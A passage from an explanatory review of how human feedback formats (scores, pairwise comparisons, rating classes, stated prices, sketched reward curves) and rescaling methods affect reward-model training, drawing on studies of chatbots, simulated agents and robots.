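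In the 2014 paper, the researchers also combined the answers of five people at a time. On a scale from −1 to 1, the mean squared error for city distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. Scores had slightly lower error for spelling mistakes, 0.350 against 0.358, but that gap is much smaller than the variation between groups of five. Neither format was precise, since even 0.168 means a typical error of 0.41. The researchers had also rescaled every set of estimates to run from exactly −1 to 1, which gave the comparison estimates a scale that comparisons alone could not provide.

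### One labeller per clip

Comparisons have to overlap, because if Ana compares only her own clips and Ben only his, nothing connects the two sets. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) examines an extreme case, in which each of two reviewers sees just one item and may use any scale. It shows that scores can still do better than guessing, provided that the items are assigned to the reviewers at random.

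Suppose two reviewers each score one of two items. One reviewer would give the worse item 2 and the better one 5, and a more generous reviewer would give them 7 and 8. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 2 and 8, so the higher score is right and the gap is 6 points. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 5 and 7, so the higher score is wrong and the gap is 2 points. Someone who doesn't know the reviewers' scales can therefore beat a coin toss by trusting the higher score more often when the gap is large. The gain may be very small, but a reviewer who sees only one item can't provide any information by ranking it.

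### Rating and ranking the same answers

The format can also change which item people seem to prefer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for chatbot answers and, independently, choices between pairs of the same answers. They checked whether people chose the higher-rated answer.

| 500 pairs of answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
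| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The formats disagreed on about 59% of pairs, mostly because one of them produced a tie. A seven-point scale makes ties likely, especially when about 80% of answers score above 4, as they did here. More worryingly, the formats produced opposite winners in about a third of the pairs where neither gave a tie.

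The format doesn't explain all of this. When annotators only chose between answers, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with a tie on one side counted as half an agreement. The conflicting pairs also tended to be close in quality. Still, annotators' explanations suggest that what they noticed depended on whether they were asked to compare or rate. In one case, those who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the dense answer marked it down for being dense and for ignoring the instructions.

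The measured benefit of each format also depends on how people judge the final results. Bansal and colleagues used ratings and rankings from an AI model to train two reward models, each of which then picked the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the ranking-trained system improved on the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the ranking-trained system gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained one 5.0. A trial of sketches against comparisons should therefore measure something that depends on neither format, such as the number of apples eaten.

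### A few classes instead of a number

A labeller can also sort clips into a few named classes, such as "bad", "acceptable" and "good". *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* trains a reward model on such classes without assuming that they are evenly spaced. The method ranks the clips from lowest to highest predicted total reward and sets the class boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the labeller put in it. If the labeller called 30 of 100 clips bad, the boundary between "bad" and "acceptable" lies between the 30th and 31st clips. Training then adjusts the predicted rewards so that each clip is likely to fall into the class the labeller chose.

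Sorting clips into coarse rating classes removes the need to decide whether "good" is worth 0.7 or 0.8. Unlike a comparison, a class can also record that two clips are both bad. But the method treats all clips in a class alike, and it can work poorly when nearly all clips fall into one class.

One of the researchers tried every number of classes from two to eight on a simulated running robot. The agent learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. This fits Miller's finding that people can distinguish about seven levels when they judge one item at a time, but the robot result comes from one expert and three runs per setting. When a program replaced the expert, more classes helped on one task and hurt on another, so the best number probably depends on the task as well as on human memory.

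The larger study, with 20 participants, used only two ratings, "good" and "bad". Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them. Agents trained on the ratings did at least as well as those trained on comparisons, and participants found rating less demanding and less frustrating. This is consistent with the Mechanical Turk results, where scoring was slower than comparing, because estimating a distance in miles is much harder than choosing "good" or "bad" after one clip. Nobody measured how consistent the participants were, so the study supports coarse ratings as a quick source of labels but not as an accurate one.

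For the apple task, "far", "near" and "almost touching" would be natural classes. The coded bonus would still need one of the class boundaries to correspond to a reward of 0.7, and the class names alone don't determine where that boundary is.

### What order leaves out

Comparisons and classes both leave out how much one improvement matters relative to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this can make a training algorithm choose the wrong language model. In their example, model A gains 100 points over model B by avoiding a dangerous error in a medical answer. Model B gains 0.2 points over A on each of two other questions because of its spelling and style. B wins two of the three comparisons even though A is better by 99.6 points overall.

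To prove this, suppose a second developer also prefers A's medical answer and B's other two answers, but values the medical improvement at only 0.1. Both developers judge the three comparisons the same way, so an algorithm given only those judgments has to choose the same model for both. A is right for the first developer and B for the second, so the algorithm chooses the wrong model for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the developers agree on those too.

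The formula of Christiano and colleagues infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer, so a 73% preference becomes a one-point difference in reward and a 95% preference becomes a three-point difference. This can work for close calls. But nearly everyone will prefer a correct spelling to an obvious mistake, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preferences are close to 100%, so the formula gives them similar weight. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair of answers, so there is no frequency to measure.

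The theorem covers comparisons between answers to the same question. It doesn't rule out broader comparisons, such as asking whether a developer would rather fix the medical error or both style problems. The answer shows whether the medical error matters more than the two style problems together, and nobody has to give a number. Clips that contain several good and bad events can provide similar information if labellers see enough of the relevant combinations.

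Ranking outcomes also leaves out the size of a rare loss, as in the earlier gamble. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compares an action that always earns 0 with one that earns 1 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise. An agent that learns directly from how often each action beats the other will choose the second, although its average reward is −1.1.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers how much they would pay to get the better of two answers. An improvement they would pay $5 for counts five times as much as one they would pay $1 for. The reward model learns to make the difference between the two answers' rewards match the stated price. In theory, accurate prices for every pair of answers always lead to the preferred model.

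Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements. They reported informally that adding a price made each judgement take 6 to 10% longer than just choosing an answer. If that is right, adding prices to comparisons takes little extra time.

The researchers then tested how well models predicted prices they had not seen in training. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for a model trained on prices than for one trained only on choices, which makes the typical error about 34% lower. This is a modest test, since a model trained on prices ought to predict them better. It shows that the prices were not pure noise, which a model cannot learn to predict, but the model would also have succeeded if labellers had consistently overpaid for long answers. Squared error also penalises a model for using the wrong scale, so predictions of 2, 4 and 6 for prices of 1, 2 and 3 have a large error even though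 their proportions are right.

Labellers did not have to pay the prices they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different. Exaggeration would be a problem only if people overstated some improvements more than others. Some of the 25,000 judgements were ratings relative to a reference improvement worth 1, rather than prices.

Labellers may also differ in how freely they spend imaginary money, so the researchers propose dividing each person's prices by that person's standard deviation. This would correct for Ben's habit of halving every price, but it assumes that everyone judged improvements of similar importance. If Ana's prices for medical answers vary by about $20 and Ben's for spelling corrections by about $0.20, dividing makes a typical spelling correction count as much as a typical medical improvement. Assigning answers to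 labellers at random would largely prevent this, but the adjusted numbers would no longer be in dollars, the common unit that was supposed to be the advantage of using money.

It is not known whether two people would put similar prices on the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum had only one labeller judge each training example. On a small separate set, they report labeller "congruence" of about 67%, but don't explain whether this refers to the preferred answer or to the price.

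Prices helped in a small test of the complete argument. Labellers judged individual answers and then chose between two models that differed on only three questions. Across 401 cases, training on choices alone favoured the preferred model 83.3% of the time, compared with 90.3% when training included prices. Choices alone were therefore usually enough, even in this test. The researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

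They also trained full language models on the real judgements:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by an AI model's view of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a public benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

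The price-trained model improved on substance and lost some style, as intended, but the gains are small and the table has no error bars. A setting that controls how much training can change the model had a larger effect. At one value, the price-trained model favoured the preferred answer 65.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the other model. At another value, both favoured it 34.0% of the time.

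Prices could suit robot recordings where labellers must weigh different kinds of failure against each other. A labeller might offer $2 to avoid a slow grasp and $200 to avoid a broken camera, a hundredfold difference that is hard to express in a sketch from −1 to 1. Prices would be much less useful for deciding whether an apple is near enough to score 0.75, because nobody has a natural price for a slightly nearer apple.

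### When language models do the judging

Yu compared formats using language models as judges, so the results may not apply to people. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, read descriptions of a simulated spacecraft's attempts to land. They scored each attempt from 0 to 10, compared two attempts, or ranked a group of them. Yu checked how often each format put two attempts in the order of their true rewards, counting a tie as half right.

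| Judge | Scoring | Comparing two | Ranking a group | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

Comparing and ranking beat scoring by 7 to 10 points. Ties explain much of the gap. Without the tied pairs, the scores were right about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, though the remaining pairs were probably easier than average. The stronger judge gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9, so it seldom used the scale to separate similar attempts. The true rewards also depended on whether the engines had stopped completely, which the judges' instructions didn't mention, so some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable.

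In a separate experiment with simulated labels, the kind of error mattered more than the number of errors. Yu deliberately mislabelled about a quarter of the comparisons. The basic agent's landing score dropped from 262 to 70 when the errors fell at random, but only to 258 when they fell mainly on comparisons between attempts of nearly equal quality. Many of the conflicts that Bansal and colleagues found were also between answers of similar quality, so they may do less damage than one would expect from the 59% figure.

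Comparisons between similar attempts can still leave an agent with too little to learn from. Yu trained five agents on Flash-Lite's rankings for a task that required landing on the left half of the pad. Nearly all attempts that didn't crash ended on the left, but only 27% of all attempts landed, compared with 92% for agents trained on perfect comparisons. Almost every attempt crashes early in training, and Flash-Lite's accuracy was close to chance when two crashes were similarly bad. A person might have the same difficulty, and a ranking of failures doesn't show how far any of them is from success.

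### Using more than one format

Ratings and comparisons can be combined. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of neutral quality, whose position a program learns from the data. Both kinds of answer then help place items on one scale. In simulations with a fixed labelling budget, a mixture did better than either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the program chose which of them to compare. Quick ratings can find the promising items, which slower comparisons can then put in order.

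A labelling team could use a real picture as the reference point. For the apple task, it could assign one picture a reward of 0.7 and ask whether the apple is nearer in each new frame than in that picture. The labeller only has to compare the two, and the answer places the frame above or below the 0.7 threshold. A few more pictures would divide the rest of the scale into classes. The designers would still have to choose the pictures and their values, and labellers would still need a "can't tell" button for badly blurred frames.

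## How can a reward model be trained on numbers whose scale varies?

Better questions help only before labelling starts. A team that already has sketches drawn on different scales has to handle the differences in training. Cabi and colleagues had this problem because their annotators agreed on the order of moments within an episode but not on the scale. They report no figures for the agreement or the disagreement, so we don't know whether the scales typically differed by a tenth or by half.

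### Training on order and success

Their training method reduces two penalties, or losses, one for order and one for success. For the ranking loss, a program takes two frames from the same episode and checks whether the labeller drew one of them more than 0.2 higher than the other. If so, the loss is

max(0, prediction for the worse frame − prediction for the better frame + 0.1).

The loss is zero once the model's prediction for the better frame is at least 0.1 above its prediction for the worse one. Suppose the sketch gives two frames rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, and the model predicts 0.50 and 0.45. The order is right but the gap is too small, so the loss is 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.05. Pairs of frames whose sketched rewards are within 0.2 of each other don't affect the loss.

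The success loss applies to single frames. A frame counts as a success if the labeller drew it above 0.85:

- for a success, the loss is max(0, 0.9 − prediction)
- for any other frame, it is max(0, prediction − 0.7)

If a frame has a sketched value of 0.90 and a prediction of 0.80, the loss is 0.10. Training multiplies this loss by 10, so the frame adds 1.0 to the total, 20 times as much as the pair above.

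These losses cope well with labellers who agree on what success looks like but draw a grasp at 0.3 or at 0.6. They cope badly with Ben's half-height curves. He gives a stacked block 0.5, so none of his frames counts as a success, and training pushes the prediction for his finished stacks down to 0.7 or below. Ana's sketches push the same prediction up to 0.9. Between those two values the total loss is proportional to

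(Ana's frames) × (0.9 − prediction) + (Ben's frames) × (prediction − 0.7),

which is lowest at 0.9 if Ana labelled more of these frames and at 0.7 if Ben did. The majority wins outright. Some of Ben's order is lost too, because Ana's 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.3 and 0.15 in his sketch, and that gap is too small to count. The instruction to draw successes inside the green band should prevent the worst of this, and a team can check it by looking for successful episodes whose curves never reach the band.

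The losses also leave the size of many rewards open. Say a labeller draws 0.1 for a dropped block, 0.6 for a block held above its target and 0.95 for a stacked one. If the model predicts 0.1 for dropped and 0.9 for stacked, it can predict anything from 0.2 to 0.7 for holding without any loss. Now suppose the robot is holding the block, has time for one attempt and will stay in whichever state results. With a predicted reward of h for holding, it should try only if its chance of success is above

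(h − 0.1) / 0.8.

That is 12.5% if h is 0.2 and 75% if h is 0.7. Both values of h fit the labels, so the robot's caution would depend on incidental details of the network's training.

Ranking within episodes has another drawback, which is that it never uses the heights to compare episodes. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* proves that scores can beat rankings even on arbitrary scales. Some of the information that Cabi and colleagues discarded was therefore usable in principle, at least if they had assigned episodes to annotators at random. The proof doesn't guarantee that there was enough of it to matter.

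The robots did learn, and the table gives their success rates for lifting the green block and for stacking it on the red one. The hard condition used more varied objects, and the unseen condition used green objects that were not in the training data.

| How the agent was trained | Lifting: normal / hard / unseen | Stacking: normal / hard / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
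| Without recordings of random movement | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Only recordings of the same task | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| Learning average returns, not their distribution | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

A third agent lifted a cloth in 74% of 50 trials, with a reward model trained on 585 sketched episodes.

Cabi and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they varied the recordings. With the same predicted rewards, one agent lifted the block 80% of the time and another never did, so success rate is a very indirect measure of reward quality here. They also didn't train a reward model directly on the drawn heights for comparison, so the results don't show that order and a success band work better than the raw numbers would have. Rahtz and colleagues later did train on the drawn heights in the apple experiment.

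### Rescaling each person's numbers

A simpler fix is to standardise each labeller's values by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Whitfill and Slocum proposed a similar correction for prices.

Standardising each labeller's scores separately can fail when labellers see different material. Suppose two labellers use exactly the same scale, but one gets three early recordings worth 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the other gets three late ones worth 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. After standardising, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The early recording worth 0.3 now outranks the late one worth 0.8, although the original scores ranked them correctly.

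Random assignment fixes this only if each person labels enough clips. If correct rewards vary across clips with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average for ten random clips typically differs from the overall average by 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. Standardising the labels of someone who labelled ten clips can therefore add as much error as it removes. With 100 clips, the typical difference is 0.03. Having everyone label some of the same clips first, as in the earlier plan for the apple task, avoids the problem.

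Some current methods do not correct for varying scale. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) train the reward model to minimise the squared error between the sum of its predicted rewards over a clip and the score the clip received. Their experiments with scores used a simulated teacher that rated clips by the true reward, so its scale never varied.

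A program can fix the bottom of the scale before any teacher gives feedback. It records 50,000 steps of random movement and labels every one with the lowest possible reward. On simulated walking and running tasks, agents that started this way needed as few as 60 scores to match one that had access to the true rewards. With real labellers, this would work only if they also gave useless behaviour the lowest score. A labeller who never goes below 3 out of 10 would contradict the automatic labels.

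Yu and colleagues built a filter, STEADY, to correct the scores in their button study. They assume that each person's scores form two overlapping groups, one for moves the person likes and one for moves the person doesn't. STEADY splits the first 20 scores at their average, then adds each later score to whichever group leaves the two further apart. The distance between the groups is how far the scores in one would have to move, on average, to match the other.

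The filter assigns a new score to whichever group keeps the two group averages further apart. If a labeller has given liked moves 7, 8 and 9 and disliked moves 2, 3 and 4, the averages are 5 points apart. A new score of 7 would reduce that gap to 4.75 in the liked group and to 4 in the disliked group, so it counts as praise. If a more generous labeller has given liked moves 9, 9 and 10 and disliked moves 6, 6 and 7, the same 7 would leave a gap of 2.4 in the liked group and 2.8 in the disliked group, so it counts as criticism. The filter also gives more weight to scores far from the opposite group and less to those near it.

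To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of the 45 scorers' feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. The total reward for an attempt could range from −50 to 14, with 10 points for pressing the button. Agents trained with STEADY earned more on average than all the alternatives:

| Feedback the other agents learned from | STEADY's advantage |
|---|---|
| Good-or-bad labels from the other 45 workers | 4.22 |
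| Raw scores minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Scores split into good and bad at 5 | 4.99 |
| Scores split at the average of a sliding window of 20 | 6.07 |

Raw scores therefore did slightly worse than good-or-bad labels, but clearly better once the filter had adjusted them. The fixed midpoint was probably part of the problem. If a generous person gives a bad move a 6, subtracting 5 leaves a small positive reward for that move.

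The test never pooled scores from different labellers, so it doesn't show that STEADY could reconcile Ana's scores with Ben's. The filter also needs a mixture of good and bad behaviour. If a well-trained agent earns only 8s, 9s and 10s, the filter still treats some of them as criticism. Because the filter outputs only praise or criticism with a weight, it can't recover whether a frame deserved 0.75.

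### Giving everyone the same examples

A team can also try to stop labellers' scales from diverging. *Goldilocks* compared a scale labelled with words or numbers to one that displayed seven example items. Ten crowdworkers placed each new item on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the typical spread between people, calculated from the reported standard errors.

| What people judged | Text labels | Examples | Change |
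|---|---|---|---|
| How toxic an online comment is | 0.23 | 0.20 | −13% |
| How filling a pictured meal is | 0.20 | 0.18 | −13% |
| A person's age from a photograph | 0.09 | 0.14 | +61% |

Examples helped when people had no shared idea of what the scale meant. They made ratings of age worse, because the text version was marked in years, which everyone already understands, whereas people shown a photograph of a 40-year-old first have to guess that person's age. The study therefore recommends showing examples along with the text labels, as the apple instructions did. Even where examples helped, a spread of 0.18 to 0.20 is far too wide for a threshold such as 0.7.

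A second experiment added each person's own earlier items to the scale. Workers placed 20 items, with the first item appearing again in tenth and twentieth position. Seeing their own placements made no significant difference to how consistently they placed the repeated item. It may have helped in the 30% of sessions where the placement changed most at the first repeat, but that left only 12 to 15 sessions per group, and people with an unusually large first change would tend to have a smaller second one anyway.

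The full *Goldilocks* method asks labellers for a range instead of a single value. The labeller moves one marker up from the bottom of the scale until the new item is no longer clearly above the nearest example, then moves another down from the top until the item is no longer clearly below the nearest example. If two items' ranges overlap, the labeller can't tell them apart. Labellers took a median of almost ten minutes to give ranges for ten comments, compared with four minutes for single values. The ranges could replace the fixed gap of 0.2 in Cabi and colleagues' ranking loss. The reward model would then learn from a pair of frames only when the labeller was sure of their order, whether they were drawn 0.05 or 0.4 apart.

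### Correcting curves with comparisons

Mundnich and colleagues dropped the drawn curve entirely. They returned to the videos of changing shades of green, took one frame per second and asked crowdworkers whether a reference frame was closer in shade to frame A or frame B. A program then looked for a set of numbers, one per frame, that fitted as many answers as possible.

Such answers show how the gaps between frames compare, which a simple ranking doesn't. If three frames have true intensities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the middle one is closer to the brightest. Someone who squares every value would draw 0.04, 0.36 and 0.81, which keeps the order but puts the middle frame closer to the darkest. The comparison can therefore reveal that a scale is nonlinear, but not where it starts or how large its units are, since doubling every number or adding a constant to all of them leaves the answers unchanged.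 In a reward task, two frames with known values could fix both the starting point and the unit size.

| | Correlation with true shade | Typical error after fitting the scale |
|---|---|---|
| First video, averaged curves | 0.906 | 0.070 |
| First video, comparisons | 0.975 | 0.036 |
| Second video, averaged curves | 0.969 | 0.055 |
| Second video, comparisons | 0.971 | 0.053 |

The gain was large for the first video, which had steady stretches. For the second, another way of combining the drawn curves reached a correlation of 0.975, slightly better than the comparisons.

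Workers got 12% of the comparisons wrong for the first video and 18% for the second. For the three workers who answered most, the chance of an error depended on how close the two options were and hardly at all on who was answering, so it is reasonable to pool different people's answers without rescaling them. But the first video needed 47,052 answers at two cents each, which cost about $940 for less than four and a half minutes of video.

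Booth and Narayanan kept the curves and used comparisons only to correct them. Crowdworkers traced the level of violence in five films, cut into clips of about ten minutes with ten people per clip. The correction works in four steps:

1. A program keeps the group of workers whose curves most often move in the same direction.
2. It simplifies each curve into slopes and level stretches, then takes a majority vote on whether violence is rising, falling or steady at each second.
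3. Other workers see two of the steady excerpts and pick the less violent one.
4. The program gives each excerpt a value that fits those choices and joins the excerpts with straight lines.

They then compared each film's peak with its violence rating from Common Sense Media, a review organisation that grades films from 1 to 5. The rank correlation was 0.95 for the corrected curves and 0.15 for plain averages. The averages correlated poorly mainly because people drew close to the top of the scale in every film, although the instructions reserved the top for extreme violence. The comparisons were made across films, so they could show that one film's worst scene was milder than another's.

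With only five films, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.9. The corrected curves also did better with averages, medians, minimums and totals in place of peaks, which is some evidence that the choice of peaks didn't produce the result. But the test has one number per film, so it can't show whether the curve within a film was right. Step 2 also depends on the original workers getting the direction of change right, and for some clips their agreement was low or even negative.

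The correction also used 20,000 judgements that the plain averages didn't. At five seconds each, these would take about 28 hours, longer than drawing all 700 apple sketches at 90 seconds each. The corrected values still have no absolute meaning. To address this, Booth and Narayanan suggest adding reference scenes with known ratings to the comparisons, but they haven't tested this yet.

### Robot reward models without sketches

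Recent robot reward models combine information from within and between recordings on a much larger scale, mostly without asking people for numeric ratings. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. The model takes a video and an instruction and predicts progress from 0 to 1 at each frame.

For a successful demonstration, the progress label is simply the share of the recording that has passed, so frame 50 of 200 gets 0.25. Failed attempts usually have no progress labels, because their progress can rise and fall. The model learns from them by comparison. During training it sees two videos and predicts which one better carries out the instruction, and a program already knows the intended answer:

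- A successful demonstration beats a failed attempt at the same task, and a higher existing score beats a lower one.
- A recording of the requested task beats a recording of a different task.
- A normal video beats one that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

The total loss adds together a loss for progress, a loss for the choice between videos, and a loss for whether the task is complete at each frame. Christiano and colleagues derived the choice from the summed rewards. Here a separate output of the network predicts it, so the comparisons affect the progress values only indirectly, by changing which features the shared network uses.

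They still make a clear difference. The table shows results on recordings from places that the model had not seen in training.

| Training | Progress against time, successful videos | Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts | Final progress, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

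The first column of results is a correlation, which hardly changes. The second column is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation. If there are no ties, 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The model learned how a good attempt unfolds from progress labels alone, but it learned much more about which attempt was better from comparisons. Cabi and colleagues' annotators showed a similar pattern.

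Removing the human labellers doesn't remove the varying scale. If one operator grips the block 5 seconds into a 10-second demonstration and another grips it 5 seconds into a 20-second one, the same grasp is labelled 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. If an operator pauses, the progress label keeps rising. Playing a video backwards also suits some tasks better than others. A reversed video of a drawer opening shows it closing, but a reversed video of a robot stirring a pot still shows it stirring.

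The rewards were nevertheless good enough to improve real robots. With about 45 minutes of practice, one robot's success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85%. The rate reached only 55% with RoboReward, a model that rates progress from 1 to 5 and often gave a 5 when the robot moved the wrong object. Each rate comes from 20 trials. Liang and colleagues caution that their model may miss kinds of failure that were rare in its training data, and that it can't detect a weak grip until the result is visible.

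People still supply much of the underlying information. They operated the robots for many of the demonstrations, and evaluators gave the partial scores already in some of the datasets. The researchers also checked ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended, because operators often kept recording after that point. Nobody drew a reward curve, although other projects from 2026, such as *HELP* and *ACAP*, still collect numbers from people at selected frames.
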